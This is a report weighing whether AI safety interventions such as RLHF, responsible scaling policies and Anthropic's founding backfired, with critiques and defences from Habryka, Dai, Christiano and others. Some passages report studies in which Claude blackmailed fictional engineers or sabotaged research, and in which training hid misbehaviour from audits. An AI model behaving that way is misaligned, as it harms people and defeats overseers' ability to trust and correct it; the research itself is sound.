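# The track record of AI safety interventions once presented as robustly positive

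## What "robustly positive" means and what counts as a reversal

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The possible harms range from ordinary failures, such as a chatbot making up facts, to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. An AI safety intervention is any deliberate step to prevent such harm, such as a training method, a company policy, a law, a line of research or the founding of a company. Over the past decade, researchers and funders recommended several of these interventions as good on almost any view of how AI would develop. Critics later argued that some of them had made the danger worse.

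The main cases are reinforcement learning from human feedback, responsible scaling policies, compute thresholds, interpretability research and the founding of Anthropic. People on both sides of these disputes use words like "robust" and "backfire" loosely, so this section defines the terms.

### The basic terms

An intervention is *robustly positive* if people can expect it to do more good than harm across a wide range of views about AI and ways events could go. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes robustly positive projects as "good in many scenarios, and on many moral views". One commenter on the guide asked why a project with a good expected result should also need to be robust, since a general dislike of uncertain bets is usually a mistake. One possible reason, the commenter suggested, is that people who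 tend to overrate the benefits of their own plans and underrate the harms will overrate fragile plans most.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a claim of this form about responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. A heading in its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) reads "RSPs are desirable under both high and low estimates of risk". METR argued that people who expect catastrophe should like such a policy because development stops when tests find dangerous abilities, and that people who think the worry is premature should like it because development continues when tests don't find them. METR added in brackets that the tests had to be accurate enough.

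That bracket matters under a stricter definition. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Outcome robustness means that moving some target in the intended direction would be good. Implementation robustness means that the intervention does move the target that way, without disturbing other things enough to cancel the gain. People easily check one and assume the other. Reducing AI-caused disasters may be an excellent target, but a measure aimed at it can still make AI companies complacent or raise the risk of war between great powers. DiGiovanni doubts some of the targets too, but critics of the five interventions mostly accept the target and object to the implementation.

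The *sign* of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), whatever its size. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) put this as a question, "Do we want more or less of it?", and used funding for nanotechnology to show how the answer can keep changing. More funding looks good because of medicine and clean energy, then bad because of new weapons. It looks good again if irresponsible people will otherwise get there first, but bad if responsible people are already ahead, because extra money then only shortens the time to prepare. However, if nobody will prepare seriously until a large project has begun, the project should start at once. Bostrom went through two more reversals and saw no reason to think that the last was final.

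A *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. If a laboratory publishes a training method three months before a rival would have, the laboratory deserves credit or blame only for the effects of people having the method three months sooner, not for everything they later do with it.

A *backfire critique* is an argument that an intervention increases the harm it was designed to reduce. For example, someone might argue that a safety test won public trust for an unsafe model and that the developer released the model sooner as a result. Arguing only that the test catches nothing is not a backfire critique, because a test can catch nothing without increasing harm. The trust in this example is *false assurance*, confidence that a safety measure creates but does not justify. Another common charge is that safety work speeds up AI development by making systems more powerful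 or more profitable, a side effect known as a *capability externality*. *Displacement* is the harm done when one measure takes the place, staff or political support of a better one.

### Doing nothing, doing too little and doing harm

Critics of a safety measure may claim that it does nothing, that it does less than its backers promised, or that it does harm. Each claim needs different evidence, but writers often conflate them.

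Seat belts show the difference between an intervention that helps less than hoped and one that does harm. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding as the standard example of a safety device that changes behaviour: drivers drove more aggressively after seat-belt laws came in, which offset part of the protection. On that account, the belts did less than their promoters hoped but were still worth wearing. The laws would have done harm only if the more aggressive driving had outweighed the protection.

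Fukui's own results group reversals with null effects. Fukui, a psychiatrist, simulated groups of AI agents that talk to one another, gave some of the agents a safety instruction, and scored each group on an index of unhealthy collective behaviour. In 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instruction worked as intended in eight languages. Fukui describes the other eight as showing "amplification or null effects". That category does not give the sign of the effect, because it includes both languages in which the instruction made things worse and languages in which it made no difference.

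The complaints do connect, though, because a measure can turn negative without anyone discovering a new harm. Write B for the harm that a measure prevents and C for the harm and expense that it causes. Let A be the net good that a rival measure would have done, and p the amount by which the first measure lowers the rival's chance of happening. The net effect is then

N = B − C − pA

In a hypothetical example, a policy that prevents 10 units of harm, costs 3 and displaces nothing has a net benefit of +7. If it turns out to prevent only 2, the net benefit is −1, because the cost hasn't changed and is now larger than the harm prevented.

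Displacement can make a measure's total effect negative even when the measure works. Suppose a voluntary company policy prevents 4 units of harm and has drawbacks worth 1, for an apparent gain of 3. Suppose also that a law worth 20 had a 50 percent chance of passing, but the chance falls to 20 percent because legislators are satisfied with the voluntary policy. The expected loss is 0.3 times 20, or 6, which brings the total to −3. METR edited its page in October 2023 after some readers had a similar worry, that the page would make RSPs look like a good substitute for regulation. The edit made clear that METR did not intend them as one.

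A critic who argues that an intervention backfired can start by saying that it does little, but still has to identify a downside that outweighs the benefit or a better measure that the intervention displaced.

### The five interventions

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, trained a second model to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the reward. They wanted a way to teach goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as cleaning a table, and saw the method as a step toward systems that pursue what people actually want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,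 Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a version trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

**Responsible scaling policies (RSPs)** are published policies that tie the safeguards an AI company must have to how dangerous its models' abilities are. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards in time and prompt competitors to adopt similar rules. Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to get such policies adopted, called them a "robustly good compromise" in *We’re Not Ready* (2023). Anthropic has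 since rewritten its policy several times, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

Compute thresholds put extra legal duties on developers who use more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. They entered policy in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold of 10²⁵. These thresholds were attractive because developers can work out the number of operations before they finish a model, and because small developers fall below them.

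**Interpretability** research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding which signals correspond to which concepts. Much of the current work grew out of studies of image-recognition networks in the 2010s and later moved to language models. Safety researchers hoped it would let people check what a model is doing, and perhaps detect deception, without relying on the model's self-reports.

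**Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, is itself an intervention. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. They reasoned that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and that a leading company that was safety-minded could influence how the other leading companies behave.

The five cases are not independent, because some of the same people were involved in more than one. Paul Christiano is the first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, and METR credits him with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. Dario Amodei co-wrote the same paper and runs the company that issued the first RSP. If a small group of people shared a blind spot, it could affect several of the cases, so a count of the five should carry less weight than a count of five independent decisions.

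### The reversal scale

People say that a safety measure "turned out to be harmful" both when someone has published a good argument against it and when its inventors have abandoned it. The four grades below distinguish such situations. The scale was created for this report and is not an established one in the field. An imaginary dispute over a seat-belt law illustrates it.

| Grade | What must be true | In the case of a seat-belt law |
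|---|---|---|
| 1 | A serious backfire critique exists | An economist argues, with some evidence, that belted drivers speed and so kill more people |
| 2 | Proponents concede a real harm | Campaigners for the law accept that some pedestrians die because of it |
| 3 | Proponents withdraw or rebuild the intervention because of that harm | The campaigners ask for the law's repeal or redesign, and give those deaths as the reason |
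| 4 | Net harm is shown | Total road deaths are higher with the law than they would have been without it |

Each case gets the highest grade that it meets, and the evidence has to come before the grades. The lower three grades record what people argued, admitted and did. These are fairly easy to check but are only indirect evidence about the world, since proponents can be wrong whether they give in or hold out. Reasons also count, so an organisation that drops a measure because it has become expensive or unpopular has not reached grade 3. A warning in advance is not a concession. For example, METR wrote in 2023 that RSPs could even increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved ahead, but in the same text it judged them a clear improvement on the status quo.

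Grade 4 requires a fact about the world, and such facts are available for narrow outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues could compare GPT-3 with models of the same design that differed only in the extra training. On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, GPT-3 made things up 41 percent of the time and the retrained models 21 percent. Fukui even measured an effect that changed sign between languages. In 150 simulations, raising the share of agents with the safety instruction lowered the index of unhealthy group behaviour by a large margin in English and raised it in Japanese. The Japanese result is statistically weaker and did not hold for every family of models that Fukui tried. Still, the experiment shows that it can be possible to measure whether a safety measure helps, and that the answer can depend on the setting.

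Proponents of AI safety worry most about a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control, neither of which has happened yet. Ten years without a disaster would be consistent with a measure that worked, one that did nothing, or one that increased the risk of a later disaster without anyone noticing.

Waiting would not settle the matter either, because no one can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Medical researchers have a similar problem, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it. They handle it by giving the drug to a random subset of a large number of patients and comparing the groups' average outcomes. Researchers can't do this with the AI industry as a whole, because there is only one. Comparing companies that adopt a policy with companies that don't is a poor substitute, because the companies react to each other. If one slows down and its rival speeds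 up to take the lead, the rival's behavior no longer shows what would have happened without the policy.

Anyone who wants to show that a safety measure did net harm, or net good, has to argue what would have happened without it. For example, they have to estimate how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF, or what law a legislature would have passed if no company had offered a voluntary policy. Opponents can dispute every step of such an argument.

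## The view that safety work has repeatedly made the problem worse

Some of the harshest critics of AI safety work used to promote it. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on threats to human survival. The office cost about $70,000 a month in rent alone, and early in 2023 Lightcone decided to close it. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Pace gave practical reasons, such as the burden of running two sites. Habryka thought the work the office supported was likely enough to be harming the world that he could no longer justify funding its growth.

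He criticized most of the field. He believed that RLHF had drawn a lot of money into AI, and that much research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) was hard to tell apart from research on making them more powerful. He thought that warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, had mostly made people want to build it. He also thought that the safety community's ideas had contributed substantially to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

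Habryka saw in these cases the same habit that he saw in the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had donated heavily to the same community. In his view, people had pushed hard for ambitious plans based on a naive calculation of their benefits. But he was "quite uncertain" whether a world without the three companies would be better, and suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle turn professional.

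### Five mechanisms

The most common charge is that safety work has capability externalities, meaning side effects that speed up the development of more capable AI. For example, a company's chatbot might ignore instructions and insult customers, so nobody will pay for it. Safety researchers train it to be polite and useful. The company can now sell it, and the sales attract investors, who fund a much larger model two years before the company could otherwise have afforded one. Anyone working on dangers that appear only in the larger model then has two fewer years to prepare. The critic still has to show that those two years were worth more than the fix, and that no one else would have made the chatbot sellable in the meantime.

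False assurance does harm only if it leads someone to take fewer precautions. Suppose a model lies in 5 percent of test cases. Engineers train it on similar cases until the rate is zero, and the company, which had planned to keep the model away from customers' bank accounts, lets it make payments. If the model learned honesty only in situations that resemble the test, customers are worse off than if the company had skipped the training and kept the model away from their accounts.

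*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma and give it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour on these tests from 22 percent to about 3 percent with the best version of the training data. But this kind of training did not improve the model's scores on separate audits, and the researchers warned that it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. They could see the problem because they had other tests, and a company with only the first test would have concluded that the training had worked.

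Displacement can affect people and ideas as well as laws. Suppose ten researchers are working on a slow, unfashionable method, and eight leave for well-paid jobs patching current models. The patches work, but nobody finishes the method, which would have mattered more. Holden Karnofsky raised this possibility about alignment research in an interview reproduced in the compilation *Quotes* (2025). Habryka thought something similar had happened to debate. Influential people had privately asked him to delete posts or threaten their authors, including people who wrote that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. He also found that his community could hardly discuss slowing AI down.

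Political polarisation often starts when a government bundles a broadly acceptable measure with a divisive one. A government might pass a law that requires developers to test whether their models can help build biological weapons and also regulates biased hiring software. The opposition dislikes the hiring rules, campaigns against the whole law, wins the election and repeals it. Its members now can't support the weapons tests without seeming to join the other side, although many would have supported them before. Critics make this complaint about President Biden's 2023 executive order, which they say mixed everyday harms with the risk of extinction. To show that the order backfired, they would need evidence that Republicans would otherwise have stayed open to AI safety.

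The remaining mechanism is concentration of power. Two companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten can, and a government can supervise two more easily. In another interview in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, acknowledged this appeal but said that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

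People can agree on what a law does and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the total risk, because they start with different estimates of the chance of losing control of AI. Suppose a licensing law halves that chance but adds 3 percentage points to the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial chance of losing control at 1 in 2 will think the law removes 25 points of risk and adds 3, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 will think it removes 0.05 points and adds 3.

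### Wei Dai's argument about hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for decades, offered a more general reason to expect harm in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably hold a system back until someone solved it, as with a chatbot that helps terrorists build weapons. A problem is *illegible* if it is so obscure or hard to grasp that leaders would release the system anyway. Dai's examples are often philosophical, such as whether we can trust an AI to reason well about unsettled moral questions.

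On this view, a safety team can succeed at its task and still make the outcome worse. Suppose companies will release a very powerful system as soon as it stops helping people make weapons. The system also has a subtle flaw that no executive understands and that a few researchers will need until 2033 to fix. If the weapons problem delays the release until 2034, both problems will be fixed by then. But if a talented team solves the weapons problem in 2031, the companies will release the system with the flaw still in it.

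Dai's argument depends on four assumptions. Leaders must delay release until the problems they can see are solved. Some of the problems they can't see must be dangerous enough to matter. Solving a visible problem must bring the release forward, which it won't do if something else is causing the delay. And researchers must be able to use the extra time from a later release to make progress on the hidden problems. If all four hold, work on visible problems has low or even negative value, and the best thing a researcher can do is make hidden problems visible. Dai added that a project's value can go from positive to negative partway through, so the people working on it should consider moving to another once leaders can see its problem.

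Readers mostly disputed the premise about waiting. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems with obvious faults, fixing a fault makes the system less faulty without bringing its release forward. Another reader discussed the case that had prompted the post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. This reader thought that a poor specification of how its model should behave would not make Anthropic slow down, so without Carlsmith the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

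Dai replied that the argument still holds if it covers only problems that delay a release. That is a fair revision, but it narrows the claim, because much safety work may address other problems. Dai doesn't estimate how much safety work the narrower claim covers.

The premise about extra time is also open to doubt, because the hidden problems may depend on the visible ones. Dai credits Paul Christiano with a version of this reply, that researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. RLHF would then have been preparation for the harder task. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on. Another objection is that a problem is often easiest to study once people can demonstrate it in a real system, which is also when it becomes visible to leaders. Dai's advice would then send researchers away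 from a problem just as their work on it became productive.

John Wentworth, another critic of mainstream safety work, accepted the conclusion for a different reason. He worried less about lost time than about fixes that make the hidden problems worse, and his main example was RLHF. His argument does not depend on leaders waiting for anything.

### Early warnings and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

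The oldest case for this view concerns the warnings about AI themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky first advocated speeding up the arrival of superhuman AI and later became the best-known voice warning against it. Hagey (2025) says in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

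Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find its first investor. Millicosm's *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, describes how Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis went to America to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel, who invested in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014.

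Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

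Altman reasoned that AI was dangerous, that nobody could stop it, and that better people should therefore build it first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that it was dangerous. But Altman's conclusion also depended on his belief that AI couldn't be stopped and his low opinion of Google, so their warnings were only part of the cause.

Musk's motives were mixed as well. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports his account in court of an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk said Page would not mind AI wiping out all humans as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk gave this account eleven years after the events, while suing OpenAI, and Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* (2026) notes that opposing lawyers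 disputed how much safety had mattered to him.

The emails from the time are better evidence. In April 2016 Musk wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because it was wise to approach AI with caution and keep any one company or person from controlling it. Two months earlier he had written that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The emails show his fear of a rival's power at least as clearly as his fear of the technology.

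OpenAI was in a race with DeepMind from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". The month before, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents had warned Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

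Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) mentions Altman's view that Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky thinks that companies like OpenAI may kill everyone, so this praise was barbed and is weaker evidence than the emails.

Defenders of the early warnings reply that somebody would have founded such companies anyway. The emails partly support them. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and one researcher OpenAI hoped to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Large companies were paying heavily for AI talent without any prompting from Bostrom.

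The reply is weaker for DeepMind in 2010. LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the bet was contrarian, and most investors turn such bets down. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might have started later or smaller. OpenAI's founders would then have had less to fear from Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so one delay could have led to others. The warnings probably sped up these companies. Nobody has shown how much they sped up AI as a whole, and the spending at Google and Facebook is a reason to think the effect was smaller than the companies' later importance suggests.

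Habryka has since argued that anyone who blames the safety movement for the companies should also credit it with a long public record of taking the danger seriously, and with being one of the few sources of ideas people turn to when working out what to do about AI. He considers it plausible, but not obvious, that building the movement did net harm. On the reversal scale, the early warnings clearly reach grade 1, and they reach grade 2 if Habryka, who spent most of a decade building the movement, counts as a proponent.

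### Stories about hostile AI in training data

A newer criticism is that warnings about AI directly influence how models behave. Language models learn from internet text, including stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive their makers. A model may draw on those examples when it plays the part of an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one safe and one dangerous. The first column below covers scenarios for which they had written matching training documents, and the second covers scenarios for which they had written none.

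| What the model read about AI | Dangerous choices, matching documents | Dangerous choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary talk about AI did make these models worse, but extra stories of bad AI made little difference, and no difference in scenarios without matching documents. Contrary to the worry, after the researchers gave all four models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the one trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer dangerous choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it, although they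 also found that some ways of adding such stories did lasting harm.

After its commercial model Claude tried to blackmail fictional engineers in tests, Anthropic blamed similar material, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were falling back on what it expected of AIs in general. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. That does not prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, and the researchers mainly blamed gaps in their own safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had not covered models that act on their own.

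Neither study isolates the effect of safety researchers' warnings. Tice and colleagues removed science fiction and technical papers together, and Kutasov and colleagues point to science fiction as the likely source. In both studies, adding good examples worked well even with the bad ones left in, so developers worried about this effect have a better option than asking people to stop publishing warnings.

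## The view that the interventions were worth it and the harms are overstated

Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, still defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published about two months after ChatGPT came out. Most of his reasons would apply to any safety measure with side effects, and other defenders of the field use them too. They rarely deny that safety work can speed up AI, but they think critics overstate the effect and leave out much of the benefit.

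### A break-even calculation

Suppose that an intervention lowers the chance of a catastrophe by b percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by d days. Each lost day adds r percentage points of risk, because people have less time to prepare. The intervention does more good than harm if

b > r × d

In this invented example, Anna and Ben are judging a new training method. They agree about what it does and disagree only about the value of time.

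| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed (b) | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Days lost (d) | 30 | 30 |
| Risk added per lost day (r) | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |
| Risk added in total (r × d) | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Net effect on risk | 0.2 points lower | 0.4 points higher |

Anna thinks that losing a year would add about 4 points of risk, and Ben thinks it would add about 11. The method breaks even at about 6. Studying the method more closely won't settle their disagreement, because this figure depends on what everyone else would do with the extra time. People will think each day is valuable if they expect governments to agree on strict rules soon, but not if they expect governments to waste the time.

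*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. It argues that most practical alignment techniques both shorten the time until superintelligence and improve the odds of surviving it, so how much a technique adds to safety and to capabilities matters more than which label it gets. The post argues that RLHF does badly by this standard because it helps more with making a product sellable than with keeping a superintelligence from killing everyone.

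### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano says he never doubted that someone would develop RLHF, because companies would want it once it mattered commercially. If he is right, his work brought its side effects forward by no more than his head start over other developers.

Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, disputed this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, with little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could have gone unused for years.

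Oliver Habryka raised a different problem in the comments on Christiano's post. He recalled that people had earlier defended their work on RLHF partly by saying that it might not happen without them. He argued that they could not then excuse its side effects as inevitable, because if a step was going to happen anyway, so were its benefits.

Suppose that a rival would have produced the same training method a little later, so that only half of its effects are due to the people who got there first. Those people then removed 0.25 points of risk and lost the world 15 days. Anna's estimate falls from a gain of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.1, and Ben's from a loss of 0.4 to a loss of 0.2, but neither has a reason to change sides.

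Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently still has value, because researchers could start on the next problem sooner and companies would adopt a clean, flexible method instead of cruder fixes. He also said his team had done the work before it was a big deal commercially. Starting that early could keep most of the benefit and cause little of the harm, because safety researchers can build on a method immediately, while companies can't profit from it until they have something to sell. If the method still removed 0.4 points of risk and the time lost was only 10 days, even Ben would see a net benefit of 0.1 points.

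The head start was worth less than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only later. He had expected one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 to be enough for progress on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, but he underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. He wrote that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked on small models.

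### Whether safety researchers are too few to matter

Christiano also argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contributions should be a small part of total progress.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, tested this in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023). He started with rough figures of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He then looked at one topic, robustness, which means getting models to cope with unusual inputs. A major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of that output. Most of the 50 were about today's products, whereas an alignment researcher would choose questions that matter for far more powerful systems. Steiner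 guessed that only about 10 others were doing comparable work.

His final number is a guess, but his reasoning shows a weakness in estimates based on the number of researchers. Safety researchers look for problems that will matter in very advanced AI, so their solutions are unusually useful to anyone trying to build it.

The critics at Conjecture also objected that progress compounds, so a small push today could bring disaster much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that this is wrong if AI improves exponentially. For example, suppose that AI doubles in ability every year and that a discovery makes every system 10 percent better overnight. The field is then where it would otherwise have been about 50 days later (log₂ 1.1 is 0.14 years). The gap in ability keeps growing, but the field stays 50 days ahead, so dangerous AI arrives 50 days early. Conjecture replied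 that discoveries also attract investment, which compounds too. This supports their argument only if the money makes the field grow at a faster rate, because a one-off increase in the field's size would again shift the date by a fixed amount.

Similar reasoning applies to training programmes, some of whose graduates go to work on making AI more powerful. A commenter on a 2026 post about such programmes defended them with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, safety staff grow by 50 percent and capabilities staff by 5 percent. Someone from MATS, which trains new safety researchers, added that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. The extra capabilities researchers still bring dangerous AI closer, so a higher ratio of safety to capabilities researchers doesn't prove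 that a programme helps. But those extra researchers would have to be very productive to outweigh such a large increase in safety work.

This defence is convincing for an ordinary safety paper or an ordinary graduate, but weaker for RLHF or Anthropic, which people argue about because they had far more influence than the average project.

### Why defenders build simple fixes first

According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little reason to care what would go wrong if it worked. For instance, a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do serious damage. He worked on RLHF partly to make such problems worth studying. He argues that it is hard to persuade people to work on a speculative failure of a method that nobody has built, especially when existing models have plenty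 of mundane faults.

Another reason he gives is that more ambitious methods such as debate need the same parts as RLHF, especially a way for a model to learn from a human whose time is expensive. He adds that researchers who have only argued about a method tend to misjudge what will be difficult in practice. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail support this last point, since the researchers discovered the limits of their training only by doing it and then running separate audits.

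This is a good argument for building simple fixes, but it doesn't show that companies should sell them. A laboratory can study a polite chatbot without releasing it. Christiano accepts something like this distinction, since he granted that people could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision by OpenAI. In practice, building and selling are hard to separate, because a researcher who publishes a method can't control who uses it.

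Companies may also respond to every gain in reliability by giving their models more power. Suppose a fix makes a model safe enough to handle small payments, and its owner then lets it handle slightly larger ones. If the owner does the same after every fix, the model is always a little more powerful than its safeguards can support. Better fixes then raise the stakes without making the system safe. A commenter on the 2026 post described this pattern, and Christiano's case depends on researchers using some of their progress to prevent it.

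He does not assume all such work is good. He says a project on RLHF should have to show that it addresses an important failure, and that progress on RLHF is not the same as progress on alignment.

### The costs of holding back

Christiano compares withholding useful alignment methods to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn voters against new ones. He thinks a delay gained this way would be partly temporary. If companies leave their models clumsy, people will underestimate them, and progress will be more sudden when someone discovers what the models can do. Researchers call such unused potential an *overhang*.

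Christiano gave an illustrative calculation in a comment on the Conjecture post. Suppose a discovery makes AI look a year more advanced today. Powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips and training staff take time regardless. The world loses a year of preparation now and gets half a year back later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out. Christiano thinks later years are worth considerably more, since researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour directly and governments will be paying attention.

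He thought faster progress was probably good until around GPT-3 and probably bad by 2023. The Conjecture critics agreed there was such a turning point but placed it around GPT-2. In the calculation, r can therefore be negative in one year and positive a few years later, so the same speed-up can help at first and do harm later.

The weak point is the assumption that slower progress later would make up for half a year. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological progress, described preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies. It found that a large advance had no effect on the later rate of progress. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right, but the only data anyone cited in the discussion went against him.

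Refusing to act can also leave people ignorant of what AI can do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argues that publishing what models can do lowers the risk even if it attracts investment. The same year, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay for better measurements of language models. She expected the project to bring superhuman AI closer, but she also thought it would help convince people how little time they had and make it possible to tie precautions to a model's abilities.

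Cotra asked 47 senior people in the field whether she should go ahead, and reported the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Habryka leaned positive, although he wants AI to slow down. Nate Soares, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had no idea, and worried that the tests would create a false sense of security. Cotra chose whom to ask, and the survey measured opinions rather than outcomes. Still, it shows that people who take acceleration seriously will often accept some of it for a benefit they value more.

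### Recent defences of the field's record

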